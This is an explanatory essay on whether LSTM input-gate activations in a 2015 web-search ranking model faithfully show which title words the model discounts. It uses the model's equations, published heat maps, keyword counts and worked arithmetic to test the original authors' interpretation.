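# LSTM input-gate activations as explanations of which words a neural ranking model discounts

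## How an LSTM ranking model scores a page title against a query

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, carrying a running memory from each item to the next. In a text, the items are words. Its input gate scales how much of each word enters the memory, using values between 0 and 1. Researchers can record these values for every word of a sentence and plot them. The plot can be read as an explanation of which words the network used (those with high values) and which it discounted (those with low values).

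In *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015) plotted the input-gate activations of a model that ranks web pages. For the title of a hotel page, they found low gate values at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", and concluded that the model gives these words less weight. How well the gate values support this conclusion depends on how the model uses them to compute the final score from the letters of the title.

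### Ranking and click-through data

A ranking model scores each document against a query, and the search engine lists the documents in order of score. Large engines usually rank in two stages, as *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo et al., 2025) describes. A fast model picks several hundred or a few thousand candidates from a collection that may contain billions of documents, and a slower, more accurate model then reorders them.

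Traditional ranking formulas count shared words. BM25, the best known and a common baseline, adds up a score for each query word that occurs in the document. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for document length. Nothing else on the page affects the score. Mitra and Craswell (2018) point out in *An Introduction to Neural Information Retrieval* that for the query "Australia", this means ignoring "Sydney" and "kangaroo", though both are good evidence of what a page is about. Onal, Altingovde and colleagues (2016) call this general problem vocabulary mismatch in *Getting Started with Neural Models for Semantic Matching in Web Search*, and survey neural networks as a way around it.

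A neural ranking model learns from examples of queries paired with suitable documents. Human judges can supply such pairs, but only in modest numbers. Search engines can collect them more cheaply by logging each query with the result the user clicked. A large collection of these pairs is called click-through data. A click is a weak sign of relevance because it records only whether the user chose a result, and it is subject to biases that a line of research cited by Xu and colleagues tries to correct.

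### Two encoders and one cosine

A two-encoder model turns the query into one vector (a list of numbers) and the document into another, and compares the two only after both are complete. An early and influential example for web search was the Deep Structured Semantic Model (DSSM) of 2013, which *Neural Information Retrieval* (2016) counts among the pioneers in training deep networks on click-through data. DSSM treated each text as an unordered bag of words. Its convolutional successor, CLSM, processed short windows of neighbouring words. Palangi's group used an LSTM as the encoder so that the model could use the word order of the whole text.

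The usual comparison, and the one the group chose, is cosine similarity. If y_Q is the query's vector and y_D the document's, the score is

R(Q, D) = (y_Q · y_D) / (‖y_Q‖ ‖y_D‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1.

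The design is fast because a search engine can compute all its document vectors in advance and only has to encode the query when a user types it. The drawback is that a single fixed-size vector has to hold everything about the document that might be relevant to any query. The document's network also runs without access to the query, so all its internal values, including the gate activations, are the same for every query. For example, the word "discount" in a given title has the same gate values whether the user is looking for a discount or a street map.

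### One word through the LSTM

An LSTM's memory consists of cells, each of which holds one running number, its cell state c. To process word number t, the network uses the vector l(t) that encodes the word, its own output y(t−1) after the previous word, and the old cell states c(t−1). Each step below has its own learned weights, consisting of a matrix W for the word, a matrix U for the previous output, and a constant b. To keep results in range, the network uses two standard functions, the sigmoid σ, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

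The network first computes a candidate, the signed value that the word offers to each cell:

g(t) = tanh(W_g l(t) + U_g y(t−1) + b_g)

The 2015 paper denotes this quantity by y_g. A positive candidate would raise the cell's state, and a negative one would lower it.

Next comes the input gate:

i(t) = σ(W_i l(t) + U_i y(t−1) + P_i c(t−1) + b_i)

Each cell has one input-gate value for each word. This value, i, multiplies the candidate, g, and the product i × g is the write, the amount that the word adds to the cell. The term with P_i is a peephole connection, which makes the gate also depend on the cell's current state. The formula also includes y(t−1), so a gate value depends on the earlier words as well as the present one, and the same word can have different gate values at two places in a title.

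The forget gate has the same form with its own weights:

f(t) = σ(W_f l(t) + U_f y(t−1) + P_f c(t−1) + b_f)

It multiplies the old cell state. At 1 the cell keeps everything it held, and at 0 it loses everything. The new cell state puts the two gates together, cell by cell:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

The output gate then sets how much of each cell shows outside the memory:

o(t) = σ(W_o l(t) + U_o y(t−1) + P_o c(t) + b_o)

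and the output itself is

y(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Trabelsi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural ranking models for document retrieval*, describe the output gate as controlling how much the memory cell influences y(t), commonly called the hidden state.

As a made-up example, suppose a single cell's state is 0.40, its forget gate is 1, the candidate value for the current word is 0.80, and the output gate is 0.5. If the input gate is 0.1, the cell adds 0.08 to its state, which becomes 0.48, and the output is about 0.22. If the input gate is 0.9, the cell adds 0.72, the state becomes 1.12, and the output is about 0.40.

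The network repeats these steps for every word. The output after the last word is the sentence vector, the only output used to compute the cosine similarity. Earlier outputs affect the score only by influencing later steps.

### The 2015 model and its training

In the paper, "document" means only the title of a web page, so the text of the page does not affect the score. Palangi and colleagues lower-cased the queries and split them at white space but did no stemming, so "hotel" and "hotels" remain different words.

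A fixed table first breaks each word into letter trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three letters. With a mark for the edges of the word, "hotel" becomes #ho, hot, ote, tel and el#. "Hotels" has four of these five, so the two words enter the network as similar vectors. "Accommodation" shares no trigram with "hotel", so the network must learn to connect them. "Accommodation" does share four trigrams with "reservation", because both words end in "-ation". Trigrams also let the network represent words that were absent from training, as *Neural Information Retrieval* notes. This matters in web search because about a fifth of the queries in the group's test set contained misspellings.

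The query and the title have separate LSTMs with separate weights. Training adjusts both networks together, but only the score links them, so the same word may open one network's gates and leave the other's nearly shut.

For the ranking task, the group removed the forget gates and peephole connections from the complete LSTM described by the equations above. They know the length of each text in advance and reset every cell to zero before a new one, so in their view "forget gates are not a great help here". Peepholes help with precise timing, which hardly matters as long as the words stay in order. Having fewer weights also shortens training. Resetting the cells clears leftovers from a previous text, but a forget gate can also erase part of the memory in the middle of a text, which the reduced model cannot do. Its cell state is a running sum of writes, so a later word can cancel an earlier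 one only by writing the opposite amount.

The training data were 200,000 pairs of a query and a clicked title. An earlier short paper by the group, Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Semantic Modelling with Long-Short-Term Memory for Information Retrieval*, names Bing as the source of a click-through set of the same size. For each query the group added four unclicked titles as negatives, examples of what should score low. Training then raises the probability of the clicked title among the five. Let Δ_j be the score of the clicked title minus the score of the j-th negative. The loss for one query, the quantity that training makes small, is

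loss = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−γ Δ_j))

The constant γ magnifies the small differences between cosine scores, and the group chose its value by experiment. If all five titles score the same, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If γ were 10 and the clicked title's cosine score were 0.3 higher than that of every negative, the loss would fall to about 0.18.

The error signal starts only at the last word of each text and travels back from there, as the 2014 paper stresses. Nobody labelled any word as important or unimportant, so any pattern in the gates is a by-product of learning to put the five titles in the right order. The negatives were drawn at random from the training data. A random title set against "hotels in shanghai" will most likely be about something else, and Xu and colleagues remark that random negatives are typically too easy to challenge a model. The 2015 model therefore had little practice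 at telling one Shanghai hotel page from another.

### Results, and what came after

To test the model, the group sampled queries from a year of search logs and collected the top ten results for each from several search engines. Trained assessors graded each query-result pair "Bad", "Fair", "Good" or "Excellent". They graded the query "hotels in shanghai" and the title "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation" as "Good", and the LSTM model scored the pair 0.9161. They graded a query about a bath tub that would not turn off and a title about painting bathtubs as "Bad", and the model scored that pair 0.5944.

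The results use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for highly graded documents near the top of a ranking than for those further down, then divides the total by the total for the best possible order. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places, and NDCG@1 counts only the first. An NDCG@1 of 33.1% means that the top-ranked title had, on average over the queries, about a third of the gain of the best available title.

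| Model | Parameters | NDCG@1 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 96 cells | 14.4 million | 33.1% | 43.6% |
| LSTM, 64 cells | 9.6 million | 32.9% | 43.4% |
| CLSM, three-word window | 43.2 million | 32.1% | 42.7% |
| LSTM, 32 cells | 4.8 million | 31.9% | 42.7% |
| CLSM, one-word window | 14.4 million | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Plain recurrent network | 14.4 million | 31.7% | 42.3% |
| DSSM | 14.4 million | 31.0% | 41.7% |
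| BM25 | – | 30.5% | 38.8% |

Palangi and colleagues report that their LSTM scores 1.3 points higher in NDCG@1 than a CLSM of equal size, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the best convolutional baseline, which had three times as many parameters, is 1.0 point. They credit the gain to the LSTM's ability to encode the context and meaning of a text in one vector, but a better ranking score cannot by itself show which words the gates let through. The published gate plots have 32 rows, one per cell, so they seem to come from the smallest LSTM, which did well for its size but scored slightly below the best convolutional model in NDCG@1.

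Xu and colleagues describe how, after these results, researchers stopped designing special networks for ranking, such as LSTMs, and began adapting large transformers already trained on general text. A transformer relates all the words of a text to one another through attention, whereas an LSTM passes a memory from word to word. BERT, published in 2019, was the first such model to become dominant in ranking, followed by large language models like those behind chatbots. The two-encoder design is still used, mainly for the fast first stage, but it is now called a bi-encoder and has a transformer in place of the LSTM. The slower second stage uses cross-encoders, which process the query and document together as one text so that every query word can interact with every document word.

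### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of model explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

An explanation can be convincing or faithful to the model without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting input words, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system than without it, because a sensible-looking explanation would be a sign of a correct answer. Yet the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model worked. In more serious settings, this mismatch could do harm. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant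 will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, since people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Most readers would agree that "discount" in the hotel title matters less than "shanghai" to someone looking for hotels in Shanghai. Their agreement makes a low gate value at "discount" plausible, but it is not evidence that the model reached 0.9161 by disregarding the word.

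Gates have one advantage over an explanation that a second program writes afterwards, because they are part of the computation and the plotted number is the one that multiplied the candidate. But people usually also infer from a low number that the word counted for little in the score. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a mechanism merely because it is part of the model. Researchers had assumed that attention weights were inherently interpretable, and later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map over words as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which can be tested, for instance, by erasing the supposedly unimportant words and checking whether the output stays the same.

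Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than asking whether it is faithful or not. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Gate values might be a fair guide to a 32-cell network that has no forget gates and processes nine-word titles, but a poor guide to a larger LSTM that processes whole paragraphs.

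## The published gate pictures and what was read from them

Palangi's group drew gate pictures for only two query-title pairs, so the pictures can show that a pattern occurs but not how often. A revised version of the paper, *Deep Sentence Embedding Using the Long Short Term Memory Network* (Palangi, Deng and colleagues, 2015), reprints the pictures and adds word counts from a network that also processes each text backwards. Readers can check the group's interpretation of the gates against these counts, which are a second measurement of the same words and often disagree with it.

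### How to read a gate heat map

A heat map is a grid of squares whose colours stand for numbers. To make one for the input gates, a researcher feeds a text to the trained network and records every cell's gate value at every word. Each row represents a cell and each column a word position, so the square in row 12 and column 7 shows cell 12's gate value at the seventh word. The 2015 pictures have 32 rows and ten columns.

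A suppressed word appears as a column in which most squares have the colour of a low value. A word with low gates at 25 cells can still enter the other seven through gates that are much more open, and a description such as "most of the cells" does not identify those seven.

For each text, Palangi and colleagues drew four grids, showing the input gates, cell states, output gates and outputs. For the hotel query and the hotel title, all the grids share one colour scale, with marks from −0.6 to 0.4. More than half of that scale covers negative values, which cell states and outputs can take but gates cannot, so the differences between gates are squeezed into the remaining colours. They concede in a footnote that the shared range may hide the structure, and they print a larger copy of the hotel title's input gates in an appendix, but with the same scale.

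The grid has ten columns even when the text is shorter, and the columns after the last word are padding, with values of zero that appear as green. There are seven padding columns for "hotels in shanghai" and one for the nine-word hotel title. The low gate values in the hotel title are a light green-yellow, close to the green of the padding, so someone who did not know where the text ended could mistake the padding for strongly suppressed words.

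The bathtub pictures have other scales. The four grids for the query share a range from about −0.3 to 0.4, while each grid for the title has a range of its own:

| Grid for the bathtub title | Lowest mark on the scale | Highest mark on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Input gates | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Cell states | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Output gates | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Outputs | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Colours can therefore be compared only within one scale. The bathtub title is the only text for which the scale gives a good idea of how large the input gates were. If the group fitted each scale to its data, as the separate ranges suggest, every input gate at every word of this title was roughly between 0.10 and 0.22. The most open gate then let through two or three times as large a share of its candidate as the most closed one. Even at "bathtub", every gate let through less than a quarter of its candidate, so the gates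 that look high in this picture were still fairly low.

Training seems to have lowered the input gates across the whole bathtub title, and somewhat further at particular words. The group started from small random weights, and the sigmoid function gives about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so all the gates must have started near 0.5. The title's output gates are still near that value, but its input gates are far below it at every word, including the words the group regards as important.

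A 96-cell network, the size that ranked best, could divide up the words differently, and the group published no gate pictures for one.

### The hotel title

In the first pair, the query is "hotels in shanghai" and the title is "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation". Palangi and colleagues report that most of the input gates have very small values at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", the third, seventh and ninth words of the title. They don't name any suppressed words in the query.

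The title contains every word of the query, including "shanghai" twice. None of the three suppressed words occurs in the query. The group does not mention "in" and "and", which most people would consider less informative than "accommodation". They present the three words as an example of what the gates do, so other columns may also be low.

They conclude from the picture that the input gates reduce the effect of the three words on the sentence vector, and that the similarity between query and title is therefore "not affected by these words". The second claim is much stronger. A word with a reduced effect on the vector can still change the similarity, unless it has no effect at all or its effects happen to cancel.

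### The bathtub title

The other pair has the query "how to fix bath tub wont turn off" and the title "how do you paint a bathtub and what paint should you use yahoo answers". The group treated the title's last five words as a single item, so the title fills all ten columns without padding. They report very small values for most cells at "you", "and", and both occurrences of "paint".

They describe these low values as light blue. If the colour scale runs from dark blue through green to red, as such scales commonly did, light blue is some way above the bottom. On a range from 0.10 to 0.22, it would be perhaps 0.13 or 0.14, more than half the highest value in the grid.

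One would expect a ranking model to play down words like "you" and "and", but not "paint". The page is about paint, which makes it useless to someone whose bath tub won't turn off, and the assessors graded the pair "Bad". A model that disregarded "paint" would miss the best evidence in the title that the page is a poor match.

Palangi and colleagues say the gates take low values, reducing the effect of these words, because training maximizes the similarity of a query and a document "if they are a good match". They give the same explanation for the hotel title, which the assessors judged a good match, but it does not fit the bathtub title, which is a bad match for its query. The gates also could not have responded to the quality of the match, because the title's network has no access to the query. An explanation would have to refer to the role of "paint" in titles generally, and the group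 does not provide one.

The score of this pair, 0.5944, does not show whether "paint" affected the sentence vector. The word may have dropped out completely, but the rest of the title would still be about a bathtub, so the score would have to be low for other reasons, such as the lack of anything like "fix" or "turn off". Or "paint" may have reached the sentence vector despite its low gates and made it less similar to the query.

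The group concludes that the sentence vector "only takes useful information from any new input", and that input gates make this possible by detecting and attenuating useless information. They also call the model robust to noise and say that "extensive examples" support their findings. These conclusions go well beyond the gate examples they discuss, which are the two titles above.

### Counting the cells that change at a word

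The same paper also describes a way to find important words from the cells' outputs instead of the gates. The group takes the ten cells most active in the finished sentence vector and follows their outputs y(t) from word to word. When a cell's output changes enough at a word, they assume the cell has detected a keyword, and they count how many of the ten cells do so for each word. They do not say how large the change has to be. They leave out the first word because all the cells start at zero and nearly all of them change when it arrives.

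The revised version of the paper gives two counts for most words, one from each direction of a bidirectional model. One LSTM processes the text from left to right, and another, with its own weights, processes it from right to left. A word is a keyword if both counts are above 4. The left-to-right counts are identical to those Palangi and colleagues printed in the earlier version, which listed a bidirectional model as future work. These counts must therefore come from the original one-directional network, so they are the right ones to compare with the gate pictures.

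The tables below combine these counts with the reported gate values. The last column gives the counts for a plain recurrent network without gates, which the group trained for comparison.

| Hotel title | Low input gates reported | LSTM, left to right | LSTM, right to left | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shanghai | | – | 4 | – |
| hotels | | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| accommodation | yes | 3 | 5 | 7 |
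| hotel | | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| in | | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| shanghai | | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| discount | yes | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| and | | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| reservation | yes | 4 | – | 6 |

| Bathtub title | Low input gates reported | LSTM, left to right | LSTM, right to left | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | | – | 5 | – |
| do | | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| you | yes | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| paint | yes | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| a | | 0 | 8 | 3 |
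| bathtub | | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| and | yes | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| what | | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| paint | yes | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| should you … | | 4 | – | 7 |

In the hotel title, only "discount" has more than 4 in both directions. "Hotels" has 4 and 6, "hotel" has 8 and 4, and the second "shanghai" has 8 and 1. In the bathtub title, only the second "paint" qualifies, with 8 and 9, while "bathtub" has 9 and 4. Each title therefore has exactly one keyword under the group's rule, and the group had described both words as suppressed by the input gates.

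Relaxing the rule does not remove the conflict. If a count of 4 were enough, "hotels" and "hotel" would become keywords, but "discount" would still be one. In the bathtub title, "bathtub" and the first "paint" would become keywords, as the second "paint" already is.

The rule works better on the queries. In "how to fix bath tub wont turn off", "bath" (7 and 7), "tub" (6 and 6) and "turn" (5 and 7) qualify, while "to" has only 0 and 1. In "hotels in shanghai", "in" has 0 in both directions. "Hotels" (6) and "shanghai" (7) have only one count each because each is the first word in one of the two directions.

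Palangi and colleagues conclude from the tables that keywords activate more cells than unimportant words do. In the left-to-right counts, this holds for "in", "a" and "do", which activate 0 or 1 cells, compared with 8 for "hotel" and 9 for "bathtub". It does not hold for the seven words that the gates are supposed to have suppressed. Across the two titles, these words activate an average of 4.3 cells, and the ten other words with a left-to-right count average 4.1. In the bathtub title alone, the gap is wider, at 4.5 against 3.4.

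The right-to-left counts often differ greatly from the left-to-right counts. "A" rises from 0 to 8 and "do" from 1 to 9, while the second "shanghai" falls from 8 to 1. Because two networks trained on the same task can differ this much, a high count in one of them is weak evidence that the word itself is important.

The comparison with the plain network was meant to show what the LSTM adds. The group points out that the plain network gives 6 of its ten most active units to "in", 4 to "you" and 3 to "a", where the LSTM has 1, 1 and 0. They leave out the cases that go the other way. "Discount" has a higher count in the LSTM than in the plain network (5 against 3), and so do both occurrences of "paint" (7 and 8 against 4 and 4). If low input gates kept words out, the LSTM should have lower counts mainly at the suppressed words. But the two networks have the same total, 30, over the seven suppressed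 words, and the LSTM's total is lower over the ten other words, 41 against 58. The two networks differ in more than their input gates, so this is not a clean test of gating, but the counts don't support the idea that the gates shut out these particular words.

The plain network scored the hotel pair 0.8165 and the bathtub pair 0.7016, while the LSTM scored them 0.9161 and 0.5944. The group takes this as a sign that the LSTM is closer to the assessors, who rated the hotel pair "Good" and the bathtub pair "Bad". But a search engine never has to compare these two scores, because it ranks titles for one query at a time. The scores also do not show that the gates at particular words produced the difference.

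### Why the gates and the counts can disagree

A cell's output depends on its output gate as well as on what it holds. With no forget gate, as in the reduced model, the change in a cell's output at word t is

y(t) − y(t−1) = o(t) × tanh(c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)) − o(t−1) × tanh(c(t−1))

Suppose the input gate is shut, so that the word writes nothing. The change is then

y(t) − y(t−1) = (o(t) − o(t−1)) × tanh(c(t−1))

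which is zero only if the output gate stays the same or the cell is empty. The scales for the bathtub title show that such changes could be large enough to matter. Take a cell with a state of 0.20. If its output gate rises from 0.35 to 0.55, the lowest and highest marks on the scale, the output rises from 0.07 to 0.11. That is a big step in a grid whose outputs have marks from −0.1 to 0.1. The method would count it as the detection of a keyword, even though the new word added nothing to the cell and only exposed what earlier words had left there.

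Conversely, the method can miss a word that has entered the memory. If a word writes 0.08 to the same cell, raising its state from 0.20 to 0.28, while the output gate falls from 0.50 to 0.36, the output stays at about 0.10.

So the count of 5 for "discount" does not prove that the word wrote anything to five cells. The word may instead have opened or closed output gates, which would still affect the network but would not appear in a picture of the input gates. That effect could also carry over to later words, because the output at each word feeds into all the gates at the next.

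The two methods can also disagree because they look at different cells. The group calls a word suppressed when most of the 32 cells have low gates, but counts keywords using only the ten cells that are most active at the end. If the gates at "discount" were low in 22 cells, the word would count as suppressed, but the other ten cells could in principle be the ones used to count keywords, so it could also count as a keyword. The 22 low gates therefore wouldn't show that the word hardly mattered. The size and sign of the candidate also matter, since a small gate can multiply a large candidate.

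The counts also have weaknesses. A cell whose output jumps at "discount" and drops back at "reservation" adds to the count of both words, although little of either change may remain in the sentence vector. The selection of cells may also be incomplete. The colour scales for the ten most active cells start at zero, so the group either ignored the sign of the outputs or considered only cells with positive outputs. Leaving out strongly negative cells would miss some of what contributes to the ranking score, because matching negative entries in the title and query vectors raise the cosine similarity just as matching positive entries do.

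The cell states offered a better measurement. In a model without forget gates, a word's write to a cell is the cell state after the word minus the cell state before it, so subtracting each column of the cell-state grid from the next gives every write in the title, with its sign. The group published these grids only as colours, without the numerical values.

### Cells and topics

Palangi and colleagues also claim that each cell usually collects words from one topic. To show this, they take 20 queries, half about food and half about health. For each query, they find the keywords at the five most active cells, using the change in output as before, and list each keyword under its cell. Cell 26 has "recipes", "bakery", "pizza", "chicken" and "sausage". Cells 2 and 6 have mostly medical words, such as "infection" and "pregnancy".

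Other cells are less consistent. Cell 8 has "sauce", "diet" and "sausage", but also "hospital" and "blood". Many words appear under several cells. Because all 20 queries belong to one of two topics, a cell that combined food with a topic outside those two, such as travel, would look like a pure food cell in this table. The table also depends on the keyword method, and it describes the query's network rather than the title's. However, training favors similar use of each cell in both networks, because the cosine compares their vectors entry by entry.

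If cells specialize, even loosely, the usual reading of a gate picture is unreliable. A word about food doesn't have to enter a cell for medical terms, so it could have low gates at most cells and still have a large effect through cell 26. Counting the low squares in a column treats all cells as equally relevant to every word. For the hotel title, it would be more useful to know which cells "discount" entered and whether the query's vector has large values there.

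### What two examples can establish

The pictures show that low input gates occur at words with a clear meaning, not only at "and" and "you". Both occurrences of "paint" have low gates, although they are five positions apart and follow different words. This suggests that the gates respond to the word itself as well as to its place in the sentence, but a single title is not enough to prove it.

The test set had about 900,000 query-title pairs, and the group does not say how they chose these two. They also do not report how often the gates are low at "discount" in other titles, or how often they are low at words like "hotel", so readers cannot tell how common the pattern is. If low gates were just as common at "hotel", the low gates at "discount" in the Shanghai title would be a coincidence.

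More examples would answer the question about frequency, but not the question about the score. If the three words do not affect the similarity, the hotel title should still score about 0.9161 without "discount", and the bathtub title should still score about 0.5944 without either "paint". A deletion test, the kind of erasure check that Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, would check this. The group had the trained model and both titles, so the test would have taken very little work, but they give only the scores of the complete titles.

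## What an input-gate value settles and what it leaves open

One can work out from the LSTM's equations, without running a deletion test, how informative a low input gate can be. The input gate only scales the candidate value at one step. The ranking score also depends on the candidate itself, the later words, the final output gate and the query's vector, and any of these can make a word with low gates matter or a word with high gates not matter.

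### The cell state as a weighted sum

At every word, a cell keeps a fraction f of what it held and adds the new write. Substituting this rule into itself removes the running state and leaves only the contributions of the words. After three words, starting from an empty cell,

c(3) = i(3) × g(3) + f(3) × i(2) × g(2) + f(3) × f(2) × i(1) × g(1)

For a text of T words, the same substitution gives

c(T) = Σ_t w(t) × g(t), where w(t) = i(t) × f(t+1) × f(t+2) × … × f(T)

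Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derive this formula and argue that it describes most of what an LSTM does in practice. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already used the same expansion to score words. Each cell has its own weight for each word. The weights lie between 0 and 1 but need not add up to 1, so a wide-open gate at "hotel" does not lower the weight of "discount".

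The input gate is only the first factor in a word's weight. Suppose a cell's input gate is 0.9 at one word, and its forget gate is 0.7 at each of the five remaining words. The word's final weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.15. If the input gate is 0.3 at the last word, that word's final weight is 0.3, twice as much. A heat map of the input gates would make the earlier word look three times as important as the last one.

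Levy and colleagues note that the weights can only shrink as the text goes on, which favours recent words. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) encounter the same product of forget gates when they trace a network's output back to its inputs. They point out that unless the forget gates equal 1, the product tends to fall exponentially with distance, so only the last few words get any share of the output.

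Murdoch and Szlam tested whether the later forget gates matter. They scored words in two ways, once by the change in the squashed cell state when the word arrives, and once with the later forget gates multiplied in. They then used the high-scoring phrases from each method in a simple classifier that looks for matching strings. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, accuracy was 86.5% with the forget gates and 81.2% without them. On questions about films, it was 74.3% with them and 69.4% without. On single sentences from film reviews, it was slightly lower with them, at 76.2% compared with 77.4%. So ignoring the forget gates seems to do the most harm in long texts, where more of them come between a word and the end.

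To show what a simplified LSTM remembers, Levy's group plotted the whole weight w(t) instead of the input gate alone. In a network that predicts the next word, common function words faded quickly, while rarer words that signal the topic lasted over very long distances. In a network that works out grammatical structure, the function words useful for syntax tended to last.

The 2015 ranking model has no forget gates, so every factor after the first equals 1:

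c(T) = Σ_t i(t) × g(t)

Palangi and colleagues write out this sum as a step in deriving their training equations. The only weight on each candidate is its input gate. A gate value of 0.1, whether at the second word or the eighth, means that a tenth of that word's candidate is still in the cell at the end of the title. Input gates are therefore a better guide to which words the model discounts here than in an ordinary LSTM, although the group removed the forget gates for other reasons and does not mention this advantage.

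### The gate as an upper limit

The write depends on the candidate as well as the gate. Because the candidate lies between −1 and 1, the gate value by itself sets only the maximum size of the write. With a gate of 0.10, any word can add or subtract at most 0.10.

The gates for the bathtub title seem to lie between 0.10 and 0.22, so the limits they set are too close together to rank the words. A gate of 0.13 at "paint" would let the word add anything from −0.13 to 0.13 to a cell, and a gate of 0.22 at "bathtub" would let that word add anything from −0.22 to 0.22, including almost nothing. The gates would rule out a direct contribution from "paint" only if they were practically zero in every cell, and none of them are close to zero.

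Nor does a low gate imply a small write. Consider two words that reach the same cell:

| | Input gate | Candidate | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that looks suppressed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Word that looks important | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The suppressed word changes the cell 1.5 times as much as the other word. This can happen because the gate and the candidate have separate weights, and training can limit a useless word's effect through either. It may close the gates at "in", or leave them open and give "in" a candidate near zero. If gates and candidates rose and fell together in the trained model, the gates would be a fair guide to how much each word changes the cell, but the group published no candidate values.

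One reason to expect sizeable candidates at some of the suppressed words is that those words contain many letter trigrams. "Accommodation" has 13 and "reservation" has 11, while "hotel" has five. The network sums one weight per trigram before applying tanh, and a sum of more terms tends to be further from zero, though the trained weights could easily override this tendency.

The sign of the candidate value also matters. If the input gate is 0.6 for two words with candidate values of 0.5 and −0.5, the gate values make both words look important, but their contributions to the cell cancel.

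Arras and colleagues treat gates as controls on the flow of information, not as information themselves, so they give all the credit for the product i × g to the candidate and none to the gate. The gate still affects how much credit the candidate receives, because that depends on how much is written to the cell, but the gate's value has no meaning apart from the candidate it multiplies.

### Why a large write can leave the score unchanged

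The cosine compares only directions, so the effect of a write on the score depends on where the title's vector already points. A made-up model with two cells shows this. The query's vector is (1, 0), and the title's output gates are equal, so they cancel out of the cosine. The cosines in the table are computed after applying tanh to the cell states, as in the model.

| Cell states before | Next word | Gate | Candidate | Write | Score before | Score after |
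|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0) | "hotel" again | 0.60 | (0.50, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (0.60, 0) | "discount" | 0.10 | (0, 0.90) | (0, 0.09) | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| (0.30, 0) | "discount" | 0.10 | (0, 0.90) | (0, 0.09) | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| (0.60, 0.20) | "hotel" again | 0.60 | (0.50, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.939 | 0.964 |
| (0.60, 0.20) | "discount" | 0.10 | (0, −0.90) | (0, −0.09) | 0.939 | 0.980 |

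In the first two rows, the repeated "hotel" has a gate value six times as high as that of "discount" and writes more than three times as much to the memory, but the score doesn't change because the title's vector gets longer without changing direction. "Discount" changes the vector's direction slightly, which lowers the score. In the third row, the same write lowers the score about three times as much because the memory contains less to outweigh it.

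The last two rows begin with a title that does not match the query perfectly. "Hotel" now improves the match, but "discount" improves it more by cancelling part of the mismatch.

The general rule comes from the derivative of the cosine. Write u_Q and u_D for the query's and the title's vectors scaled to length 1, R for the current score, and δ for a small change in the title's vector. Then

change in R ≈ δ · (u_Q − R u_D) / ‖y_D‖

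The right-hand side is zero if δ points in the same direction as the title's vector, but generally not if δ points elsewhere, and a shorter title vector makes the effect larger. The appendix of the 2015 paper includes the same expression in other symbols, because training has to compute how the score changes with each network's output. The group does not apply it to the words of the hotel title.

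Palangi and colleagues concluded that "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation" do not affect the similarity. On this arithmetic, the word most likely to leave the similarity unchanged is the second "shanghai" or the second mention of a hotel, since it is likely to push the vector in the direction it already points. Whether a shift of 0.014 matters depends on the competing pages. It would not move the hotel title below a page about bathtubs, but it could reorder two pages about Shanghai hotels.

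### Effects that pass through later words

A word can also change the memory without writing to it, because the output at each word feeds into the next word's gates and candidate. In a model without forget gates, the total effect of word t on a cell is

c(T) with the word − c(T) without it = i(t) × g(t) + Σ_k [i(k) × g(k) − i′(k) × g′(k)]

The sum runs over the words after t, and i′ and g′ are the values i and g would have if word t were missing. The input gate at word t appears only in the first term, whereas a deletion test measures the whole right-hand side.

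A word whose input gate is closed can still change what the cell stores by changing the next word's input gate. For example, a cell might have a state of 0.60 and an output gate of 0.5, so that its output is about 0.27. If "discount" then arrives with its input gate closed but raises the output gate to 0.8, the state stays at 0.60 and the output rises to 0.43. If the next word's input gate is σ(−1 + 2 × previous output), it will be 0.46 instead of the 0.39 it would have been without "discount". With a next candidate of 0.80 in both cases, the write is 0.37 instead of 0.31. "Discount" has therefore added 0.06 to the cell, but the heat map shows the increase as a slightly brighter square at the following word.

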